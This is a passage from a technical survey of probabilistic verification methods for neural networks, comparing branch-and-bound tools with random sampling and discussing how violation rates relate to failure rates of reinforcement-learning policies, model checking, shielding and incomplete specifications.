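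### Why boxes and not polytopes

PV needs the probability of every region it settles, which is easy to compute for a box. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its interval. The polytopes of a ReLU network would follow its slanted borders exactly, which boxes can only approximate, but exact integration over polytopes, as in weighted model integration, is much harder.

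Boxes also work for many distributions with dependent inputs, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which specify how each variable depends on some of the others. For correlated normal inputs, PV starts from independent ones and adds a linear layer in front of the network to create the correlations. If the precondition is a polytope, PV bounds the probability that an input meets the precondition and violates the output condition, and the probability that an input meets the precondition. It then divides the first by the second.

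All of this requires a known input distribution. A probability box, or p-box, replaces the single distribution with a lower and an upper limit on it. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) build on a method that uses p-boxes to derive guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks. They describe that earlier method as too conservative.

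### Results against earlier tools

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop with a ten-year-old four-core processor and no graphics card. They first compared it with FairSquare, a fairness verifier that also divides the input space into boxes. FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, which is much slower than bound propagation. The benchmark has 18 problems about networks with only one or two hidden units. PV solved all 18, while FairSquare reached the 15-minute time limit on four. On the other 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

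The benchmark's input distributions allow impossible values, such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted them to realistic ranges, one of the networks that had passed the fairness test failed it under two of the three distributions.

SpaceScanner, a tool by Converse and colleagues, divides the input space into polytopes. Its comparison with PV used one ACAS Xu network and 25 reference inputs. For each reference input and each of the five advisories, the task was to compute how often the network gives that advisory when the first two inputs vary by up to 5% of their range. PV took 21 seconds on average, and at most 209, to bring the limits within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Converse and colleagues reported an average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner on a more powerful computer. Neither SpaceScanner's code nor the ACAS Xu training data is public, so the two sets of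 reference inputs differ. These problems are much easier than φ2 because only two of the five inputs vary.

To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues created a benchmark called MiniACSIncome from US census data. A network with ten hidden units predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and PV must determine whether the network treats men and women equally by the demographic parity measure. The number of input variables to the network rises from one to eight.

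| Input variables | Possible inputs | Time for PV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over an hour |

PV found that all seven networks it could settle were unfair. With up to three variables, running the network on every possible input was faster than PV. From four to seven variables, each added variable almost doubled PV's time but multiplied the number of possible inputs by 5 to 18. The eighth variable, age, multiplied the number of inputs by almost 80, and PV exceeded its one-hour limit.

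Network size had little effect. With four variables, PV handled a single layer of 10,000 hidden units about as easily as a layer of 10. This may not hold in general, because the larger networks were no more accurate than the small one and may have learned an equally simple border.

### Why the number of inputs is the limit

In the one-ReLU example, halving the sides of the boxes roughly halves the gap between the limits and doubles the number of undecided boxes. With two inputs, the border is a line, and covering it with half-size boxes takes twice as many. With three inputs, the border is a surface, and covering it takes four times as many. In general, halving the gap with d inputs takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is 16 times with five inputs and 256 times with nine. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, cutting every side in half once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

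Random sampling needs four times as many draws to halve its error, however many inputs the network has. By this estimate, branch and bound narrows its limits faster than sampling when the network has one or two inputs, at about the same pace with three, and more slowly with four or more.

The published results for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, fit this fairly well. If 16 times the work halves the gap, 60 times the work should shrink it by a factor of about 2.8. On property φ2, extending PV's running time from one minute to one hour shrank the gap by factors of 2.7 and 2.6 on two networks, and by a factor of 7.4 on a third. Sampling for 60 times as long would reduce the error by a factor of 7.7 on any network.

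### Cutting along the border

PV cuts each box in the middle, regardless of where the border runs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses samples to decide where to cut. Its tool picks the undecided box with the highest probability and draws random inputs from it. If some are safe and others unsafe, it mainly keeps inputs whose outputs are close to breaking the condition. It then fits a regression tree to these inputs, which divides the box into smaller boxes that roughly follow the border. Finally, it checks each new box with CROWN. The samples only determine where the cuts go, so a poor sample slows the tool down but can't make the limits wrong.

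They compared this with ProbStar, a tool by Tran and colleagues that tracks a set of inputs and its probability distribution through the network layer by layer. ProbStar splits the set whenever a ReLU could be active or inactive, so it works only for ReLU networks. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the gap between the limits was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points for the new tool and 4.6 to 12.0 points for ProbStar. The new tool took 47 to 386 seconds with a graphics card, and ProbStar took 145 to 747 seconds on several processor cores. Without parallel computing, the new tool was still 2 to 23 times as fast as ProbStar.

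Li and colleagues also tested a branch-and-bound method that always cuts the longest side. It didn't finish on any of the nine networks within two hours. They attribute the method to Boetius and colleagues, but it lacks PV's better rule for choosing cuts. The results also can't be compared with PV's results on φ2, because the distribution and output condition differ. Li and colleagues count an input as a violation if "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score, rather than the highest as in the original property.

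They also tested two nine-input networks that control a simulated rocket landing. The table gives the gap between the limits, in percentage points, with both tools running in parallel.

| Network and property | ProbStar | Time | Li and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, right tilt | 71.5 | 141 s | 65.2 | 34 s |
| First network, left tilt | 83.2 | 225 s | 26.5 | 24 s |
| Second network, right tilt | 55.4 | 225 s | 23.1 | 19 s |
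| Second network, left tilt | 35.7 | 117 s | 7.9 | 13 s |

The new tool is clearly better, but a gap of 65 points leaves the rate almost completely unknown. Both tools ignored regions with a probability below 0.1%, so they could have reached narrower gaps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

### Splitting on neurons

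The leading verifiers for yes-or-no questions usually split on neurons instead of inputs, considering separately the inputs for which a given ReLU is active and those for which it is inactive. In the one-ReLU example, a single split gives the exact violation rate, which boxes never reach. There are no violations when the ReLU is inactive, and when it is active the violations form a triangle that covers exactly 18% of the square. But splitting on neurons produces regions that are polytopes, and the verifier has to compute their probabilities.

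*BaB-prob* applies this idea to violation rates. In each branch, the tool replaces every ReLU that could still be active or inactive with linear bounds. The lower bound on the branch's probability is the probability that a random input satisfies one list of linear inequalities, and the upper bound uses a second list. Once the tool has fixed every ReLU in a branch, the two bounds are equal, so in principle it always finishes.

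Each tool had two minutes per problem to determine whether a network still scores the correct answer above one wrong answer, with a probability of at least 95%, when normally distributed noise disturbs the input. The table gives the share of problems each tool solved. For BaB-prob, it gives the result of the better of two versions.

| Networks | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
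| Text classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Digit images, six layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| Digit images, ten layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV works better when the network has few inputs, and BaB-prob works better when it has many. When the noise is small, most ReLUs stay either active or inactive over the whole noise range, so the number of splits BaB-prob needs depends on the remaining ReLUs and not on the number of inputs. BaB-prob still performs poorly on the largest networks.

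However, the results of these tests aren't certain. Computing the probabilities of polytopes exactly took too long, so BaB-prob estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. The stated confidence is above 99.99% for nearly all problems, but the tool sometimes continues until the calculated confidence is high enough, and the confidence formula doesn't correct for these repeated checks.

If the answer is statistical anyway, it is simpler to sample the network itself. 180 noisy inputs without a violation are enough to show, with 99.99% confidence, that the violation rate is below 5%, as the test requires. More inputs are needed if the true rate is closer to 5%, but 180 runs are far fewer than 100,000 samples for each probability. The developers also used a sampling program as the reference when they checked their tool's answers on small networks.

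### φ2 on the same networks

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli used ProVe_SLR, an exact counter, to measure the φ2 violation rate of three ACAS Xu networks. ProVe_SLR also divides the inputs into boxes and uses bound propagation, with a graphics card to process many boxes in parallel. But it returns a rate only at the end, while PV has valid limits at any time. (No finite set of boxes fits a slanted border, so "exact" here must mean exact up to some smallest box size.)

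Boetius and colleagues ran PV and ε-ProVe on the same three networks and took the ProVe_SLR results from Marzari and colleagues. The last row of the table shows the calculated interval that a million random inputs would typically give at 99.9% confidence, if the exact rates are right.

| | Network 4.3 | Network 4.9 | Network 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rate (ProVe_SLR) | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |
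| Certain bounds after 10 seconds (PV) | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.90% to 4.13% |
| Certain bounds after 1 minute (PV) | 0.61% to 2.26% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 1.55% to 3.10% |
| Certain bounds after 1 hour (PV) | 1.12% to 1.75% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 1.97% to 2.57% |
| Upper limit at 99.9% confidence (ε-ProVe) | 3.61% (65 s) | 0.73% (20 s) | 4.52% (57 s) |
| A million random inputs (calculated) | 1.39% to 1.47% | 0.14% to 0.16% | 2.15% to 2.25% |

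For networks 4.3 and 5.8, PV's upper limit holds with certainty and, after 10 seconds, is already lower than the one ε-ProVe took about a minute to find. PV did less well in a comparison of all 36 networks, where its upper limit after one minute was lower for 16 networks and ε-ProVe's was lower for 20. That comparison also gives better ε-ProVe results for the three networks in the table, for example 2.43% in 41 seconds for network 4.3. Boetius and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of ε-ProVe results differ.

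The upper limits given for ε-ProVe are probably about half a percentage point too low. They appear to be the share of inputs outside the safe boxes, leaving out the violations that ε-ProVe's guarantee allows inside them (up to 0.5% in Marzari and colleagues' experiments). For four networks the stated upper limit is 0.00%, which no finite sample can establish.

In one minute, PV proves that the violation rate of network 2.7 is between 1.27% and 4.31%. CountingProVe took four hours to find an interval of almost the same width.

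Other properties are much harder for PV. After an hour, it had narrowed the violation rate only to between 0% and 30% for property φ7 on one network, and to between 0% and 15% for φ8 on another. A lower limit of 0% means it had not yet found any box consisting entirely of violations.

### How many random draws would do the same?

Running a million random inputs takes about half a second and estimates network 4.3's violation rate to within about 0.04 percentage points. PV's interval after an hour is about eight times as wide. The table gives similar comparisons for the other methods, showing how many random inputs would match the width or tolerance of some published results at the stated confidence, and how long they would take to run at 2 million per second.

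| Published result | Published time | Confidence | Draws needed | Time for the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV, network 4.3: 1.12% to 1.75% | 1 hour | 99.9% (PV: certain) | 15,000 | 0.01 s |
| PV, two varying inputs: within 0.1 points | 21 s on average | 99.9% (PV: certain) | up to 11 million | 5 s |
| CountingProVe, ten inputs: 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min | 99% | 5,500 | under 0.01 s |
| CountingProVe, network 2.7: 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min | 99% | 1,000 | under 0.01 s |
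| NPAQ, a rate of 0.15%, within a factor of 1.8 | up to 24 hours | 80% | 15,500 | 0.01 s |
| NPAQ, a rate of 70%, within a factor of 1.8 | up to 24 hours | 80% | 33 | under 0.01 s |

(The ten-input network is the one that Marzari and colleagues call Model_10_76. The NPAQ rows use the formula of 23 divided by the rate, and the range from 0.15% to 70% covers most of the NPAQ results described earlier. The times are rough, since the researchers used different computers.)

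Sampling is faster in every row, usually by a factor of more than 100,000. The gap is much smaller in the second row, where only two inputs vary. There, PV computes guaranteed bounds in about 21 seconds on an old processor, while sampling could take 5 seconds on a faster computer. We would expect a smaller gap with two inputs because the number of boxes grows with the number of inputs that vary.

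The comparison with sampling is similar when NPAQ is run at higher precision. At ε = 0.1, NPAQ took between 3 and 9 hours on the fairness formulas, while sampling would need about 28,000 draws to estimate a rate of 2% with the same tolerance and confidence.

### What the slower methods offer in return

Boetius and colleagues argue that guaranteed bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications, such as medicine or autonomous flight. But reducing a confidence interval's chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only about 3.4 times as many draws, and a million draws would still estimate network 4.3's violation rate to within about 0.07 points. At that confidence level, a programming or rounding error in the verifier is probably a greater risk than an unlucky sample. Even a guaranteed bound can be wrong in practice if the assumed input distribution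 is inaccurate.

The advantage of certainty is clearest when the goal is to prove that there are no violations at all. Branch and bound can prove this by showing that every box is safe, which no number of samples can do. In practice PV is slow at this. For the four networks on which ε-ProVe found no violations in one second, PV's upper limits after a minute were still between 0.54% and 1.37%. A standard verifier is a better choice for such proofs because it doesn't need to compute probabilities, so it can split on neurons freely.

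Approximate model counters have the best theoretical case for very rare violations, but the published NPAQ results involve rates high enough to measure by sampling. Bounds that hold with certainty are loose relative to the rate when violations are rare. For network 4.9, which has a violation rate of 0.15%, PV's lower bound after an hour is about half that rate and its upper bound is about twice it. Branch and bound could do better if bound propagation quickly ruled out all but one small region of the input space, but none of these φ2 results show that.

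Methods that divide the input space also show where the violations are, so developers can retrain the network there or build a shield, which hands control to a backup system whenever the input isn't in a box known to be safe. If PV stored its boxes for network 4.3 after an hour, those proven safe would cover 98.25% of the φ2 inputs. The backup would take over on the remaining 1.75%, only slightly more than the 1.43% on which the network violates φ2. ε-ProVe's boxes can serve the same purpose and are available for more inputs, but each may contain a small share of violations. Random samples identify only individual violating inputs, so developers would have to guess how far the unsafe region around each one extends.

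### The methods side by side

The table shows the largest network sizes and input counts in the tests described so far, but larger ones may be possible.

| Method | Guarantee | Access needed | Largest network | Inputs | At low violation rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Additive, or multiplicative with enough draws | Running the network | 50 million hidden units | No limit | Draws grow as one over the rate |
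| Multilevel splitting | None | Running the network, with a score for each output | About 2 million parameters | At least 784 | Reaches extremely low rates, but can miss isolated regions |
| NPAQ | Multiplicative | Weights of a binarized network | About 50,000 parameters | 100 binary | Same relative precision at any rate |
| BDD4BNN | Exact | Weights of a binarized network | A few hidden layers of up to 100 units | 784 binary, few of them changed | Exact at any rate |
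| Exact weighted model integration | Exact | Weights | 96 ReLUs | 3 | Exact at any rate |
| CountingProVe | Lower and upper limits with stated confidence | A verifier for the network | 300 ReLUs | 10 | Upper limit stays above about 1.4% at the usual settings |
| ε-ProVe | Upper limit with stated confidence, and a map of safe boxes | Running the network | 300 ReLUs | 22 | Upper limit stays at 0.5% or above at the usual settings |
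| ProVe_SLR | Exact | Weights | 300 ReLUs | 5 | Took 12 hours at a rate of 0.15% |
| PV | Certain bounds | Weights | 10,000 hidden units in one layer, or 300 in six | 5 real-valued, or 7 census variables | Lower limit can stay at 0% for a long time |
| ProbStar | Certain bounds | Weights of a ReLU network | 300 ReLUs | 9 | Wide gaps in the published tests |
| Probabilistic hulls (Li and colleagues) | Certain bounds | Weights | 300 hidden units | 9 | Narrower gaps than ProbStar, but still several points |
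| BaB-prob | Certain in theory, statistical in the tests | Weights | Image classifiers with several convolutional layers | 3,072 | Tested only against a 5% threshold |

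## Does the share of unsafe inputs tell us how often a policy fails in use?

ACAS Xu network 4.3 violates φ2 on 1.43% of the inputs in the φ2 box. An aircraft operator would rather know what share of flights will include a bad decision. That share can be much higher or lower than 1.43%, because a policy's actions influence which inputs it receives next.

### From volume to runs

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

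- The violation rate, with all inputs equally likely, is a share of the input volume.
- The per-step rate is the probability of a violation at a random step in actual use. It gives more weight to inputs that the policy meets often.
- The run failure probability is the probability that a whole run, such as one flight, contains at least one violation.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and its policy sees only the distance to the left wall, from 0 (touching it) to 1 (the far side). The specification forbids steering into a wall. Two policies both break it when the distance is below 0.02 and nowhere else, so each has a violation rate of 2%. The first policy keeps to the middle of the corridor and gets that close to the wall in one step out of 100,000. The second hugs the wall and gets that close in one step out of ten. (Scraping the wall doesn't end the run.)

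| | Middle of the corridor | Close to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 2% | 2% |
| Per-step rate | 0.001% | 10% |
| Run failure probability over 100 steps, if steps are independent | 0.1% | 99.997% |

The policies behave differently only on the other 98% of inputs, where both obey the specification, and a violation rate does not measure that difference.

The last row also assumes that steps are independent, which is rarely true. Under that assumption, a policy with a per-step violation rate of 1.43% has a probability of 0.9857¹⁰⁰, or about 24%, of completing 100 steps without a violation, so about 76% of runs contain at least one. But an aircraft's position one second from now is close to its position now, so violations tend to occur in consecutive steps.

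If 1.43% of steps violate the specification, a run of 100 steps contains 1.43 violating steps on average. If every visit to the unsafe region lasts ten steps, there are 0.143 visits per run on average, so at most 14.3% of runs contain one. At one extreme, 1.43% of runs consist entirely of violations and the others have none. At the other, every run contains one or two violating steps. The per-step rate alone is therefore compatible with any run failure probability from 1.43% to 100%.

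A policy that chooses badly in only one state can still fail often in use. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in the ice. A policy that copies an expert in every state except one, where it heads for a hole, has almost perfect accuracy but can perform badly.

### Violation rates and collisions

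*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) proposed the violation rate as a safety measure for policies that learn by trial and error. The paper's tool, ProVe, computes the rate by branch and bound with interval arithmetic.

They describe the rate as an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. The robot that stays close to the wall is a counterexample, since its violation rate is 2% but it violates the specification in 10% of its steps. Their evidence comes from CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They recorded the states that a policy visited in 10,000 runs and found that the violations were in states it rarely visited. The rate therefore overestimates how often that policy fails, but this doesn't make it an upper bound for other policies.

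Corsi and colleagues also compared violation rates with collisions. They selected six collision avoidance networks that all earned the maximum reward in training, and measured how often each broke two rules: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. They estimated collisions by comparing each network's advisories with the correct ones in a dataset of dangerous situations, rather than by simulating flights.

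| Violation rate | Estimated collisions | Violation rate divided by collisions |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% | 3.5 |
| about 40% | 9.34% | 4.3 |
| about 30% | 8.22% | 3.6 |
| about 20% | 5.04% | 4.0 |
| about 10% | 3.71% | 2.7 |
| about 5% | 0.72% | 6.9 |

Both measures rank the six networks in the same order, which supports using the violation rate to choose between networks. But the ratio in the last column varies too much to convert one measure into the other. A seventh network satisfied all 15 standard ACAS properties and still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so even a violation rate of zero on a long specification doesn't guarantee safety.

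A policy's success at its task is a poor predictor of its violation rate. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained policies to steer a water-monitoring boat to a target, and the best training method reached a success rate of about 95%. One rule was to go straight or turn right when an obstacle is close on the left. Successful policies from one training run broke this rule on 9.3% of inputs on average, while those from another never broke it.

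Corsi and colleagues found that violation rates were low early in training, when robots had not yet learned the task and tended to stay still or circle the same point. The rates rose again late in training, as the robots learned shorter and riskier paths. Someone who selected policies by violation rate alone might choose one that has not learned the task.

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, compared the share of unsafe inputs with the states a policy visited when controlling a simulated surgical robot that lifts fat away from a kidney tumour. A penalty for leaving the safe workspace reduced the average violation rate over 11 properties from 27% to 3.07%, and the robot exposed the tumour about as well as before. The rate was still 24.4% for one property, which is meant to keep the instrument away from the spine.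 However, the policy rarely entered the states that cause violations over 1,000 simulated runs. Pore and colleagues warn that a disturbance could still push a real robot into one of these states, with fatal consequences.

### Training and shielding

Developers can also use the violation rate to improve a policy. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) used it as a penalty while training wheeled robots to reach a target without a map. The usual penalty applies only when the robot collides, but this one depends on how often the policy would choose a forbidden action in a small box around a risky state, so the robot gets information about nearby states without crashing in them.

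Computing the violation rate exactly at every step would be too slow, so it is estimated from random inputs. Averaged over three properties, 100 samples gave a rate of 76.00% in 0.05 seconds, while ProVe gave 76.53% in 2 minutes and 37 seconds.

They then tested the best policies in an unfamiliar environment. The collision score rises with each collision, and the violation score measures violations around the states the robot visited.

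| Training method | Targets reached | Collision score | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Penalty for violations | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Limit on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The violation score ranks the methods in the same order as the collision score. The evidence for rates measured by volume is weaker. In the training environment with fixed obstacles, the average rate measured by a verifier was 37% for the violation penalty and 40% for the collision penalty, but rates for individual properties varied between training runs by much more than the gap between these averages.

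*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) measures violations under conditions closer to actual use. The method retrains a navigation policy in areas where it has had trouble, then uses a verifier to measure how often the policy violates collision avoidance in those areas.

For shielding, ProVe stores the boxes where violations occur, and a controller checks at every step whether the current input lies in one of them. The boat has 0.1 seconds per decision, and searching its list always took less than 0.09 seconds. A robot arm in Corsi and colleagues' experiments had 0.01 seconds per decision, which was enough at the low violation rates they measured. At a rate of about 12%, the search would have taken 1.02 seconds, far too long.

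A shield can only change the next action, and by the time it intervenes, every available action may be dangerous. To find out how often a policy gets into such situations, we have to analyze whole runs.

### Simulating whole runs

The simplest way to measure the run failure probability is to simulate many runs and count the failures. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) do this for neural policies in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. They model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after an action. Once a policy chooses the actions, only the random outcomes remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain that a computer can simulate.

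Their test case is Racetrack, in which a vehicle has to reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall, and each attempt to accelerate or brake may fail at random. Some networks were highly unsafe, which could not be seen from the standard measures of learning.

Randomly sampling whole runs gives the same guarantee as randomly sampling single inputs and requires the same number of samples. About 26,500 runs give an error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence, regardless of how many states the task has or how long the runs are. Steps within a run can depend on one another, because the method counts runs and only the runs have to be independent. The required memory doesn't grow with the number of states.

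The original tool needs a formal model of the task. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a tool that works on any simulator with the Gymnasium interface, a common standard in reinforcement learning.

The number of runs still limits what we can conclude from a simulation. *ROVER* (2025) checks a driving policy for the video game Mario Kart against formal safety rules, using 100 recorded runs. Even if none of 100 runs breaks a rule, the failure probability could be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence.

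### Calculating the failure probability exactly

When a task has a limited number of states, a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that a run fails without sampling. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for neural policies. The tool starts from the initial state, computes the network's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. A model checker called Storm then computes the probability of ever reaching a failure in the resulting Markov chain. The chain records which states can follow each state, so the calculation doesn't assume that steps are independent.

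In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a policy that plans repairs for three bridges over 20 years. The last row of the table describes this policy. The other rows come from the 2022 experiments, which ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Task | States in the full model | States in the policy's chain | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 18% of runs end in the water | under 1 s |
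| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Never runs out of fuel | 5 s |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 471 steps to a collision on average | 56 min |
| Same, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 546 steps | 70 min |
| Same, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Failed | 110 min before failing |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | 3.55% of runs include a bridge failure | 51 s |

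Following a single policy can make the problem much smaller, as in the taxi and bridge tasks, but it doesn't help if the policy can reach almost every state. On the 10 × 10 grid, the robot and two obstacles can each be in 100 places, which gives 100³ = 1,000,000 states. A third obstacle would raise this to 100 million.

For rare failures, this approach can be much faster than simulation. The model checker took 57 seconds to calculate that the bridge policy has a 1.17 in a million probability of ever using up its budget. Estimating this probability by simulation to within a factor of 1.8 at 80% confidence would take about 20 million runs (23 divided by the probability).

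The full model can also show how well any policy could do. Gross found that the best possible policy would never let a bridge fail within the 20 years, so a better policy could avoid the whole 3.55%. But in Frozen Lake, even the best policy falls into the water in 3 runs out of 17, or about 18%. All of the learned policy's falls happen at one square, with water on both sides, where it chooses "left". Because the agent slips on the ice, "left" has a one-in-three chance of ending in the water, while "up" and "down" each have a two-in-three chance. A rule against stepping towards water would count "left" as a violation, and a shield enforcing that rule would double the risk at that square.

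These results are exact only for the model. Gross made up some of the bridge deterioration probabilities and warns against relying on the absolute figures. COOL-MC also requires discrete states and a policy without memory. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a medical model small enough to check in full, and notes that full checking becomes infeasible for larger models.

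*Verified Probabilistic Policies* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles continuous states by grouping similar ones into regions. If a policy chooses its actions at random, the probability of each action can vary within a region, so the method uses a range for each probability. For example, if the policy brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in some region, the calculation uses the value in that range that leads to the most failures. This gives a guaranteed upper limit on the run failure probability, but the limit can be far too high if the regions are large. Gross and colleagues note that the method works only for certain network architectures, because it translates the policy into a mixed-integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers).

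### Could a model counter handle several steps?

In principle, a model counter could also measure the probability that a run fails. The formula would need one copy of the network for each step, a description of how the environment responds to each action, and a condition that at least one step is a failure. If the environment is deterministic, the projected count over the initial state is the number of initial states that lead to a failure.

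If the environment is random, we can add random bits as extra inputs. For example, two bits per step can represent a one-in-four chance that the brakes don't respond. We then count the combinations of starting point and random bits that lead to a violation, and their share of all combinations is the probability that a run fails. The approximate count has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as before, and it doesn't assume anything about whether violations come in streaks.

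The formula grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one copy of a binarized policy takes 100,000 variables, 35 copies take 3.5 million, about the size of the largest formulas NPAQ could solve, even before we add the environment. The random bits also make the XORs longer. A random XOR has 10 variables on average when the only random bits are the 20 for the starting point, but 510 when each of 100 steps adds another 10. The solver would also have to reason about long chains of decisions, which could slow it down much more than we would expect from the formula's size.

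None of the counting experiments described so far unrolls a policy in this way. For yes-or-no questions, Gros and colleagues cite earlier work that represents both the policy and its environment as ReLU networks and uses a mixed-integer program to check several steps. A model checker has an advantage when runs often revisit the same states, because it stores each state once, while an unrolled formula needs a new copy of the network for every step.

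### Inputs that never occur

A count over raw sensor values includes many inputs that no sensor would produce. In Marchesini and colleagues' navigation task, the robot has 11 laser distance readings. One property fixes the front reading to a narrow range near zero and lets the other ten take any value between 0 and 1. If we draw those ten readings independently, the chance that every reading is within 0.2 of its neighbours is about one in 10,000. Real scans also jump at the edges of obstacles, but most of the counted inputs look like noise rather than scans of a room. The problem is worse for images, as in NPAQ's trojan counts.

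Weighted counting can give realistic inputs more weight, but it needs a model of which inputs are realistic. If a learned model's probability for every set of inputs is within one percentage point of the true probability, the violation rate can also be wrong by up to one percentage point. An error of that size makes an estimate of one in a million meaningless, however precise the count is.

The right distribution also depends on the policy. Retraining the policy or adding a shield changes which states it visits, so a model of the old states may no longer apply. Simulation avoids this problem because each policy generates its own inputs, although the simulator can be wrong too.

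### Incomplete specifications

Writing down every rule that matters is hard, even in simple tasks. Marchesini and colleagues found that their hand-written properties did not cover some of the unsafe states that the robots encountered in training. They therefore had the program create a new property around each such state, forbidding the action that had led to it. For a simulated drone, properties were so hard to write by hand that the researchers used only automatic ones. An automatic property forbids only one action, so it misses cases in which several actions are unsafe.

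A long specification can also be so strict that it doesn't help developers choose between policies. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), a standard verifier checked 780 policies against three properties about collisions and three about infinite loops. All but two violated at least one property. A violation rate could rank the other 778, but the order would depend on how each property is weighted. Pore and colleagues suggest giving more weight to properties whose violation would cause more harm.

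The measured failure rate also depends on the time horizon. The bridge policy's training and evaluation both end after 20 years, so a bridge that collapses in year 21 doesn't count as a failure. To test whether this affects the policy's behavior, Gross gave it inputs indicating at every step that it was in the last four years. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy does too little maintenance when its inputs indicate that the end is near. A specification with a 20-year horizon doesn't account for the damage this leaves after year 20.

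### When there is no formula for the required behaviour

These methods all need a precise test for failure. In computer networking, engineers can often supply one. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, formally checked requirements for learned controllers that manage internet congestion, video streaming and job scheduling. The rules for robots in this section are also easy to formalize because the inputs are distances and angles. For example, "Don't turn left if there is an obstacle close on the left" becomes a range for some inputs and a comparison between outputs.

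If the robot had a camera instead, the precondition would have to specify which images show an obstacle close on the left. Nobody knows how to write this as a formula over pixels, which is why developers train networks to recognize obstacles. Marchesini and colleagues think their approach could work for images in principle, but say it would need further research and testing.

For large language models, the output condition is also a problem, because there is no formula for "this answer is harmful" or "this plan deceives the user". Researchers use substitutes, as Jones and colleagues did when they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A more general substitute is a second network that judges the answers. A counter could in principle combine the model and the judge in one formula, but its guarantee would then apply to the judge's verdicts, not to actual harm.

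The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. We could subtract the false alarms, but only if we knew the judge's false alarm rate to well within 0.1 percentage points. To measure it that precisely, people would have to check many answers by hand and agree on which are harmful.
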